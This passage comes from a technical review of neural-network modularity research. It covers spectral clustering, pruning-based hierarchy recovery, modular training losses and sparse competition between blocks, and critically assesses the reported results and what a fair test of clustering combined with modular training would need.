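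In a convolutional network, side-by-side images would pass through the same channels, so Filan and colleagues put the two images in separate input channels. The n-cut was lower when the two images came from different classes in all four comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.38. But only four of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions before pruning, and none did afterwards.

The n-cut responded most clearly to task structure in an arithmetic task. A network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output 512 polynomials at once, each a sum of terms such as x, y² and x²y². Each term other than the constant appears in 256 of the polynomials, so it makes sense to compute it once and reuse it, and x²y² can be built from x² and y². After pruning, the average n-cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffles. This gap is larger than for any ordinarily trained image classifier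 with the same hidden layers. The score therefore seems to respond to reusable parts, at least when a task has many of them.

Filan and colleagues also mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. The n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. It should have been lower than both if different neurons processed the two kinds of picture.

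### Recovering a hierarchy by pruning

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested hierarchies more directly in *Neural Sculpting*. Most of their tasks were Boolean functions, which turn one list of zeros and ones into another through simple steps like AND and OR. Because the researchers wrote the functions, they knew which steps formed each subfunction, which inputs it needed and where later steps reused it.

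Ordinary training did not reproduce this structure in the weights. In one task, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and two others only on the last two. To measure the link between an input and an output, the researchers multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and summed the products. Links between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than links between related ones in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three, although every network solved the task perfectly.

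Another task had a bottleneck, where three intermediate results were used to compute two more, and 16 outputs then reused those two. Hidden layers of three and two neurons are enough for this task, but ordinary networks spread the work over nearly all their neurons, however wide the layers were.

Patil and colleagues therefore changed the training:

1. Train the network, then remove the neurons whose loss seems to matter least for performance.
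2. Retrain and repeat until the network can no longer match its original accuracy. Go back one step and continue with smaller cuts.
3. Do the same for individual connections, removing the smallest weights first.
4. In each layer, group neurons that have paths to similar sets of later neurons. Use a modified version of Q to choose the number of groups, with extra tests for the possibility that the whole layer is one group.
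5. Merge groups in neighbouring layers if they send most of their connections to each other.

Removing connections alone revealed the separate inputs but usually failed to recover the three neurons at the start of the bottleneck. Removing neurons first and then connections recovered both.

The method worked well on Boolean functions when the network had more layers than the function had levels. On a function with five levels, it found only the separate input modules in shallower networks and merged the rest. The success rate also fell when subfunctions shared more of their inputs, and rose when more outputs reused the subfunctions.

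On handwritten digits, the method worked better when the parts of the task did not have to interact. When networks had to name each of two digits separately, it found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. A harder task used digits from 0 to 7, converted each to three binary digits, and combined these binary digits in three output functions. The method usually found the three output modules, and in deeper networks it also found the two input modules. But it rarely divided the middle layers correctly, and often put all their neurons in one module. The researchers suggest that even their deepest networks may have been too shallow.

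*Neural Sculpting* is good evidence that clustering can detect a hierarchy once the wiring reflects it, so the clustering alone is less likely to explain the poor results on ordinary networks. But the paper's method differs from those of Filan and Lange, and its pruning may have created the structure that the clustering then found. The failure in the middle layers is also discouraging, because one module's results have to reach the next through those layers.

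### A modular task can have a solution without modules

All these experiments begin with a task that has parts, but the trained network may not have the same parts. To add two digits shown in separate images, a network could read each digit and add the results, but it could also learn a separate pattern for each of the 100 possible pairs. Every pattern would need both images, so no group of neurons would process only one of them. A clustering result that showed no groups for reading individual digits in this network would be correct.

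A network can also separate two functions without separating its neurons, as in the earlier network where each hidden neuron held a mixture of a and b. In that network, input a has two paths to output b, with products of ½ and −½, which cancel. The measure that Patil and colleagues used ignores signs, so it gives this link a strength of 1, the same as the link from a to its own output. Their deeper networks must have done something similar, because they answered perfectly, which means that an irrelevant input never changed an answer.

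Separate wiring also does not guarantee separate functions. In the digit-adding network, both halves computed the whole sum. According to Lange and colleagues, Béna and Goodman observed in 2021 that modules do not always process information separately, even when the connections between them are extremely sparse.

A negative result on a modular task could therefore mean either that the search was poor or that the network solved the task in another way. For the image classifiers, the negative results are reasonable evidence against a few large blocks of neurons with little connection between them, because some scores did respond when the inputs were separable. They are much weaker evidence against small or nested modules, which the same methods could easily have merged.

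### What a fair test needs

To remove the ambiguity, researchers need networks whose internal parts they know. They could set the weights by hand or compile them from a program, and then use ablation to confirm that every planned module works as intended. The digit-adding network would be a suitable template if it had groups for strokes, loops and carrying as well as whole digits, because it would then have several levels, modules of different sizes and parts that use one another's results.

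The next step would be to make the modules gradually harder to find, by strengthening the connections between them, duplicating neurons or rotating a layer. This would show at what point each method fails. Tabatabaei and colleagues did this for artificial graphs by raising the share of edges between groups from 10% to 60%. Similar tests on neural networks would show whether modules are normally detectable when 70% of the weight leaves each group.

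The test also needs networks without modules, to measure false alarms. Patil and colleagues included a function whose parts all depended on one another, so the right answer was a single module. But they used different thresholds for Boolean functions and for digits. In a fair test, researchers would fix such settings before seeing the answers and would not tell the method how many groups to find.

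Finally, a test should score the result against the planned partition at every level, because the wrong groups can still have a good n-cut or Q. The Jaccard index is one suitable measure. It divides the number of pairs of nodes that are together in both partitions by the number that are together in at least one. For the ring of 30 cliques, merging neighbouring cliques in pairs raises Q from 0.876 to 0.888 but lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.44. Hand-built networks are probably tidier than trained ones, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model, and even a method that succeeds on them might not.

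## Combining modular training with clustering

Räuker and colleagues recommended combining clustering with modular training in a single sentence, which leaves open the question of which should come first. There are three possible orders:

- Train the network to be modular, then cluster it to find where the boundaries ended up.
- Cluster the network early, then continue training so that the connections between those groups shrink.
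- Alternate between the two, so that the groups can change as the weights do.

Clustering can reveal less when the researcher chooses the groups before training. If the training penalty requires a list of groups, the researcher only has to find out what each group does. If the penalty rewards separation without specifying the groups, the researcher has to cluster the trained network to find them.

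### Penalizing eigenvalues, then clustering

Filan, Casper and colleagues tried the first order on a small scale a year before the survey, in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They trained networks with an added loss penalty that makes them easier to divide, then applied spectral clustering.

The penalty uses the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, the matrix on which spectral clustering relies. In the earlier four-neuron example, the second eigenvalue was 0.5, the same as the lowest n-cut for two groups. In general the two are not equal, but theorems known as the Cheeger inequalities connect them: the smaller the second eigenvalue, the more easily the graph splits in two. Later work extended this to more groups and higher eigenvalues. Filan and colleagues penalized three of them:

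loss = ordinary loss + 0.1 × (λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)

Gradient descent can reduce this penalty because each eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal. In the four-neuron example, strengthening an edge between the groups raises the second eigenvalue by 3/16 per unit of weight, and strengthening an edge inside a group lowers it by 1/16. The penalty therefore mainly weakens the connections between groups. Nobody has to specify the groups, because the eigenvector indicates which neurons belong together at each step.

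If a neuron sets negative totals to zero, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the graph but not the network's answers. Training could therefore lower the eigenvalues without changing what the network computes. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

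They tested the penalty on a very small network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its input was MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Computing eigenvalues was too slow for anything larger, largely because of a coding problem that they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without, and divided each into 12 groups:

| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks better than all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
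|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut both before and after pruning. In the pruned networks, the share of a typical group's connection weight that connects to neurons outside it fell from 59% to 46%.

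The researchers say that the penalty makes networks more clusterable both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffles, with little loss of accuracy. The table only partly supports this. Before pruning, the penalized networks were harder to divide than their own shuffles. The penalty may have concentrated the weight in fewer connections, which would make a random arrangement easy to divide too. After pruning, the penalized networks were easier to divide than their shuffles on average, but they made over 50% more mistakes than pruned networks without the penalty.

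The score is for 12 groups, which may also have been a poor choice, because the second to fourth eigenvalues concern divisions into up to four groups. This first attempt at the survey's suggestion improved separation, but it did not test what the groups do, so it left specialization and composition open.

### Starting with modules

Filan and colleagues also tried a much cheaper method that changes only the starting weights. They give each hidden neuron one of c tags at random. Before training, they multiply each weight between neurons with different tags by β, a number between 0 and 1, and each weight between neurons with the same tag by

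1 + (1 − β)(c − 1)

With ten tags and β = 0.6, connections between tags shrink to 60% of their original strength and connections within a tag become 4.6 times as strong. About one connection in ten is within a tag, so the average size of the weights does not change (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1). But 46% of the weight between hidden layers now lies within tags, up from 10%. The within-group weight share, C, which squares the weights, is about 87%. Training then continues as usual, without anything to maintain the groups.

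The networks kept much of this structure. These are the average n-cuts for fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, divided into 12 groups:

| Images | Pruned | Ordinary start | Clusterable start | Shuffles of clusterable start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 |
| Digits | Yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 |
| Clothing | No | 9.88 | 8.75 | 10.02 |
| Clothing | Yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 |

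Test accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary initialization. In pruned networks trained on digits, the share of weight leaving a typical group fell from 74% to 48%, a bigger improvement than dropout, pruning or both achieved in the same kind of network.

All 20 networks had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, but this is weaker evidence than usual because the researchers had arranged the weights themselves. The result shows that the arrangement survived training, but not that the networks used it. Each tag's neurons may contribute to every function instead of specializing. The researchers did not ablate the groups, which would have tested this.

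The method barely worked in convolutional networks, where the researchers used a milder β of 0.8. In small ones, the n-cut for digits fell only from 10.69 to 10.53 before pruning, and after pruning no network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. No VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 did either, pruned or not. Filan and colleagues acknowledge that they failed to make convolutional networks clusterable by either method.

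### Shortening the connections

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), comes closest to alternating between training and grouping. It gives every neuron a position in space and charges for connections according to their length, much like the connection cost that Clune and colleagues used in simulated evolution. In its basic form, the penalty is

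penalty = λ × (sum over connections of length × |weight|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens the connections.

The earlier network that passes on two numbers, a and b, shows why both parts are useful. Suppose the two inputs are side by side, one unit apart, and the two hidden neurons are directly above them, one unit higher. A straight connection then has length 1 and a diagonal one has length 1.41. Three arrangements of the weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons work equally well:

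| Arrangement | Weights | Sum of length × \|weight\| |
|---|---|---|
| Each number goes straight up | two straight weights of 1 | 2.00 |
| The numbers cross over | two diagonal weights of 1 | 2.83 |
| Both neurons hold a mixture | four weights of size 0.71 | 3.41 |

An L2 penalty is the same for all these arrangements, but the new penalty is lower for the modular ones and lowest for the straight one. If training reaches the crossed arrangement, gradient descent may get stuck there, because gradually rotating the weights towards the straight arrangement would take the network through mixtures with a higher penalty. Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with their weights, produces the straight arrangement in one step. This doesn't change the network's outputs, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

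Swapping updates the grouping while the penalty updates the weights. Neurons that exchange strong signals should end up close together, so a person may be able to see the modules in a drawing of the network. Clustering is still needed to turn this layout into a partition by setting the boundaries between modules. Short connections have the same weakness as other kinds of separation, since neighbouring neurons may duplicate one another's computations.

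### Clustering first

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training data), used spectral clustering on the weights to divide a layer into four groups, and then trained for ten more epochs with a loss term that rewards connections inside those groups. They used fully connected networks on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The networks ended up with 99% of the weight inside groups and performed about as well as before.

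The formula for this share used the weights as they were, with their signs, so weights of 5 and −5 between two groups would cancel and count as no connection at all. A few months later, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, replaced the weights with their squares, which gives the score C described earlier. Squares cannot cancel. The full loss is

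loss = ordinary loss − λ × (sum of C over the chosen layers)

One version of the formula in the paper has a plus sign. This is presumably a mistake, because it would reward connections between groups if C is the share of weight within them. Unlike an L1 or L2 penalty, the term containing C cannot be reduced by shrinking all weights in proportion, because C depends only on their relative sizes. It can be reduced only by shifting weight from connections between groups to connections within them.

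### Why arbitrary groups were good enough

In the 2025 paper, Golechha and colleagues also stopped using clustering to choose the groups. They found that groups from gradient-based clustering started with a slightly higher C than others, but this advantage disappeared after training with the new loss, so they cut each layer into equal blocks of adjacent neurons. They also tried training normally for a while before adding the new loss term, but this made no difference, so in most experiments they added it from the start.

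This result is less surprising given that the neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training, so any block of 16 is as good as any other. The penalty is also very strong. The paper gives λ as 40 in the text and 20 in the list of settings. Even with 20, raising C from 0.25 to 0.97 in a single layer lowers the loss by 14.4, while guessing at random among ten classes gives a classification loss of only 2.3. A penalty this strong will make a network separate almost any groups it is given. C therefore measures only how effective the penalty was, and a C near 1 is no evidence that the task has four parts.

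The argument about interchangeable neurons does not apply to an already trained network. A language model's neurons have different functions before fine-tuning, and arbitrary blocks will split any groups they already form. If clustering first helps anywhere, it should help when fine-tuning a trained model. The reported comparison of clustering methods used small image classifiers, so the case for arbitrary blocks is weaker for language models.

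Golechha and colleagues also examined how the modular transformer they had trained on modular addition solves the task. In earlier work, a transformer learned to represent the numbers as sine and cosine waves. The modular version's embeddings (the activations that represent each input number) emphasize particular frequencies in a very similar way, which the researchers interpret as evidence that it learned the same algorithm. If so, the penalty changed where the calculation happens without changing the algorithm. The researchers did not report what each block does. Different blocks might handle different frequencies, and ablating the blocks one at a time could test this.

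### Smaller circuits

The main benefit that Golechha and colleagues report is that modular networks have smaller circuits. To find the circuit for each class, they repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognizing it, then measured the fraction of the network's parameters that remained. On CIFAR-10, the circuits of ordinary networks had on average 61.25% more parameters than those of modular networks, with differences between 33% and 90% depending on the class. On MNIST, the average difference across the ten digits was about 38%.

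A smaller circuit is easier to study, but the modules may not be what makes it smaller. In a layer with four equal blocks, three-quarters of the connections run between blocks, and the penalty pushes these towards zero. A network with so many weak connections would probably have smaller circuits even if its blocks had no distinct functions. Comparing the modular network with an ordinary network pruned to the same number of strong connections would show whether the grouping itself makes a difference.

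The figure is also less precise than it looks. All ten percentages for CIFAR-10 correspond to ratios of small whole numbers (an increase of 85.7%, for example, is 13 to 7), so the researchers probably rounded the circuit sizes before comparing them. The 2024 paper gives the same average, 61.25%, even though it chose its groups by clustering and used a different formula, so the 2025 paper seems to repeat the old result. If so, the best evidence for smaller circuits comes from networks that were clustered first, and it is unclear whether arbitrary blocks produce the same benefit.

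### Did the modules specialize?

Both papers claim that the blocks specialized. To support this, the researchers tested the CIFAR-10 network with only one block active and with only one block removed. One block could recognize trucks almost by itself, and the network did much worse on trucks without it. Another block was sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer. A third was sufficient for ships and also helped with airplanes and birds, which the researchers suggest may be because all three have a pointed front.

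These are the right ablations, but the papers report no equivalent results for blocks in an ordinary network. That comparison is needed because any block of neurons will matter more for some classes than for others. The network was also more than 95% accurate on every class, which is implausibly good for a network with a single convolutional layer on new CIFAR-10 images. The much larger VGG networks of Filan and colleagues classified only 86% to 91% of test images correctly. The 95% figure probably refers to training images, so some of the apparent specialization could reflect memorized examples.

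The latest version of the 2025 paper has a new title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, and a more cautious conclusion. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* summarizes it as finding that the modules did not reliably become more specialized than those in ordinary networks. The most likely reason for the change is the comparison with ordinary networks, which the earlier claims lacked. The latest version still claims that the circuits are smaller.

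### Modular language models

The same loss also separates groups in language models. In Pythia-70m, two epochs of fine-tuning raised C from 0.60 to 0.98 with two groups, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2-small on Wikipedia text and measured how far they could raise C in each feed-forward layer before performance dropped. Except in the first layer, they could raise C further for the weights into a layer's neurons than for the weights out of them. They tested each weight matrix separately, so separating all of them at once could reduce performance more.

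To find out what the blocks did, the researchers took examples that the intact GPT-2 model got right, then kept one of the four blocks active and switched off the other three. According to the main text, most examples in the modular model needed only one or two blocks, while the ordinary model often needed three or four. That would suggest that each block handles its own kind of text.

The paper's appendix defines these numbers differently, as how many of the four blocks fail when each is the only one active. A count of one means that three blocks can each produce the right answer alone, and a count of four means that none can. About 30% of examples had a count of four in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. Low counts were common in the modular model, so several of its blocks could often do the same job, like the two halves of the digit-adding network that both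 computed the whole sum. The attention layers were not modular, so they may have done much of the computation whichever block was active.

It is unclear how much modularity reduces performance. The 2025 paper reports no drop for the models and tasks it covers, but in its latest version, a modular Gemma model did worse on chemistry questions. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.7% on ImageNet-100 (100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes) when networks were retrained with the C loss. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small pictures), it rose from 47.8% to 49.0%, well within the variation between runs. The effect on performance therefore seems small for image classifiers of this size.

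### Making modules compete for inputs

If separating the weights does not make modules specialize, researchers can try to produce specialization directly. This is the aim of *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, published in August 2026. It does not penalize connections at all. Instead, the modules of a layer compete for each image:

1. Divide a layer into K blocks of neurons.
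2. For each image, measure how strongly each block responds, using the length of its vector of activations.
3. Convert these responses into probabilities, so that a stronger response means a higher probability.
4. Keep the block with the strongest response and set all the others to zero.
5. Train the network on the ordinary loss plus a routing loss.

The routing loss combines two objectives. The network should choose confidently for each image, but it should use all the blocks about equally often over many images. Both use entropy, which is low when one block has nearly all the probability and high when the blocks have equal probabilities:

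routing loss = average entropy for each image − entropy of the average probabilities

Suppose there are two blocks and two images. If the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for the first image and (0.1, 0.9) for the second, each has an entropy of 0.33. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69, so the routing loss is −0.37. If both images have probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), the loss is 0 because the second block is hardly used. It is also 0 if both have (0.5, 0.5), because neither image is confidently assigned to a block. The second objective is necessary because a block that is chosen slightly more often receives more training, improves faster and could end up being chosen every time.

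The routing loss does not use the images' labels. The researchers measured specialization afterwards by the mutual information between an image's class and the block it activates. With four blocks, this is 0 if every class is spread evenly over the blocks, and at most ln 4, or 1.39, if each class always uses the same block and the blocks are used equally. Most experiments used small convolutional networks with three fully connected hidden layers of 512 neurons, and divided only the second of these. These were the results on ImageNet-100:

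| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| C loss | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Sparse competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |

So the chosen block carries far more information about the class than it does with the C loss, at the same accuracy. Visually related classes also tended to share a block. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, did so about three times as often as expected by chance. The result held for larger designs too. In a ResNet-18 and a small image transformer, the mutual information was about 1.1 and accuracy hardly changed.

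The measure itself accounts for some of the difference. The two objectives together increase the mutual information between *images* and blocks, and training on the task tends to make the network treat images of one class alike. Nothing in the C loss makes one block respond more strongly than another, so it was bound to do badly on a test of which block responds most.

### Specialists that depend on each other

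The researchers also trained a version with the same routing loss but with all blocks active during training. The network still came to favour different blocks for different classes, but it performed poorly when it could use only the favoured block for each image, because each block had learned to rely on the others. Training with one active block at a time prevented this, since that block had to be sufficient on its own.

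The opposite problem also occurred, to a lesser degree. When all blocks were switched on in networks trained with one active block, performance fell from 58.1% to 53.5% if one layer had blocks and from 59.4% to 36.2% if two layers did. The blocks had never been active together during training, so their outputs interfered. A network's modules can therefore be specialized and individually sufficient without being able to work together, which the parts of a composite partition must do.

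Accuracy also depended on which layer was divided into blocks. Dividing the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points according to the results table (the text gives 3.0), while dividing later layers slightly raised it. The researchers suggest that early features are useful for too many classes to be assigned to a single block.

### Ablating the competing modules

The researchers also ablated the blocks, which is a better test of specialization than mutual information. They assigned each class to its dominant block, removed one block at a time, and compared the fall in accuracy on the block's own classes with the fall on all others:

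| Training | Layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap | Effective number of blocks with classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 3.32 |
| C loss | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 2.48 |
| C loss | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 1.71 |
| Sparse competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 3.99 |
| Sparse competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 3.99 |

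The drops and gaps are in percentage points. The last column is 4 if the classes are divided equally among the blocks and 1 if a single block has them all.

In the second layer, sparse competition produced a gap of 11.0 points, almost the same as the 10.6 points from ordinary training. Even arbitrary blocks in an ordinary network show a gap, because the researchers assign each class to the block that responds to it most. Without the ordinary network for comparison, 11.0 points would look like a clear success. Sparse competition does have an advantage in the third layer, where its gap is almost three times that of the ordinary network.

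With sparse competition, the gap may also reflect only how the network distributes images among blocks. In the second layer, the average drop over all classes is about 14 points, roughly a quarter of the network's accuracy. A drop of this size would be expected if removing one of the four blocks ruined the answers for the quarter of images that use it. Each block would then have a fairly weak preference for its own classes, handling about 38% of the correctly classified images from those classes and about 20% from any other class.

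The C loss produced surprisingly large gaps here, about twice those of ordinary training. This is some evidence against the conclusion that separating the weights adds no specialization. But one or two blocks had most of the classes, and a block with only a few classes can have a large gap by chance. The safest reading is that the C loss may add some specialization but does not distribute it evenly.

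### A hierarchy of classes

*Sparse Competition* also reports a hierarchy, which is relevant to composition. The researchers trained separate networks with 4, 8 and 16 blocks in one layer and checked whether pairs of classes that shared a block in a coarser network also shared one in a finer network. From 4 to 8 blocks, 28% of these pairs stayed together, compared with 14% by chance. From 8 to 16 blocks, 27% stayed together, compared with 6% by chance. With the C loss, both percentages were close to chance.

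A perfect hierarchy would score below 100% because splitting a block separates some pairs. If four blocks of 25 classes each split in half, 48% of pairs would stay together. The network is therefore a little under halfway between chance and a perfect hierarchy in the first step, and slightly over halfway in the second.

As with the language-model modules of Yu and colleagues, this is a hierarchy of topics across separate searches, and here the networks differ too. None of them contains small blocks nested inside larger ones. Each image uses only one block in a layer, so successive steps of a calculation would have to be in different layers. The researchers tried a network with four blocks in one layer and eight in the next, and saw signs of regular paths from block to block, but they describe this as preliminary and do not claim to have recovered complete circuits.

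### The experiment that would test the suggestion

These studies change several things at once, so none of them tells us whether clustering and modular training work better together than either does alone. A direct test would compare four combinations: ordinary or modular training, each with arbitrary groups or with groups found by clustering the trained network. Existing work covers parts of this:

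| | Arbitrary or preset groups | Groups found by clustering after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | Specialization (*Sparse Competition*) | Separation (Filan and colleagues); specialization (Hod and colleagues) |
| **Modular training** | Separation and circuit size (Golechha and colleagues); specialization (*Sparse Competition*) | Separation (Filan and colleagues); separation and some composition on artificial tasks (Qian and colleagues) |

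*Sparse Competition* compares ordinary and modular training at similar accuracy, but only with preset blocks. Filan and colleagues make the comparison with newly found groups, but measure only how separate the groups are. The 2024 experiment by Golechha and colleagues falls between these approaches, because they found the groups by clustering but then trained the network to have them. *Neural Sculpting* also clustered networks trained differently, with heavy pruning, and sometimes recovered a known hierarchy.

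When the researcher has chosen four blocks in advance and 97% of the squared weight lies inside them, spectral clustering should return the same four. It could still look for smaller groups inside each block. Clustering by activations, or by effects on the output, could also test whether the blocks match the network's functions. Penalties that do not specify groups, such as the eigenvalue penalty or the noise-based penalty of Qian and colleagues, do not produce a partition, so clustering is needed to get one.

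The networks should be equally accurate, because a network that hasn't learned part of a task may be easier to divide for that reason alone. The researchers could adjust the penalty's strength or the network's size until the accuracies match. They should also include an ordinary network with as many near-zero weights as the modular one, because sparse networks have lower n-cuts and probably smaller circuits, regardless of what their groups of neurons do.

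Each of the three tests then needs its own score:

- **Separation:** n-cut and C, compared with shuffled weights. The score that was part of the training loss should not decide the result.
- **Specialization:** the damage from ablating each group, compared with random groups of the same size in the same layer. Researchers should use one set of images to decide which function belongs to which group and another to measure the damage. Otherwise even arbitrary blocks will look specialized.
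- **Composition:** tasks with known steps, such as reading two digits and adding them. Ablating a digit reader should corrupt one of the numbers that reach the adder, and restoring the correct number at that point should repair the answer.

If the same clustering method found working parts after modular training but not after ordinary training, a lack of modules in ordinary networks would explain the shallow results better than a flaw in the method. If clustering failed to find preset blocks that ablation had shown to have distinct functions, the method would be at fault. If networks became well separated but their groups still did overlapping work, as the blocks in GPT-2 seem to, stronger penalties on connections would not help, and training would also have to reward the groups for doing different work.
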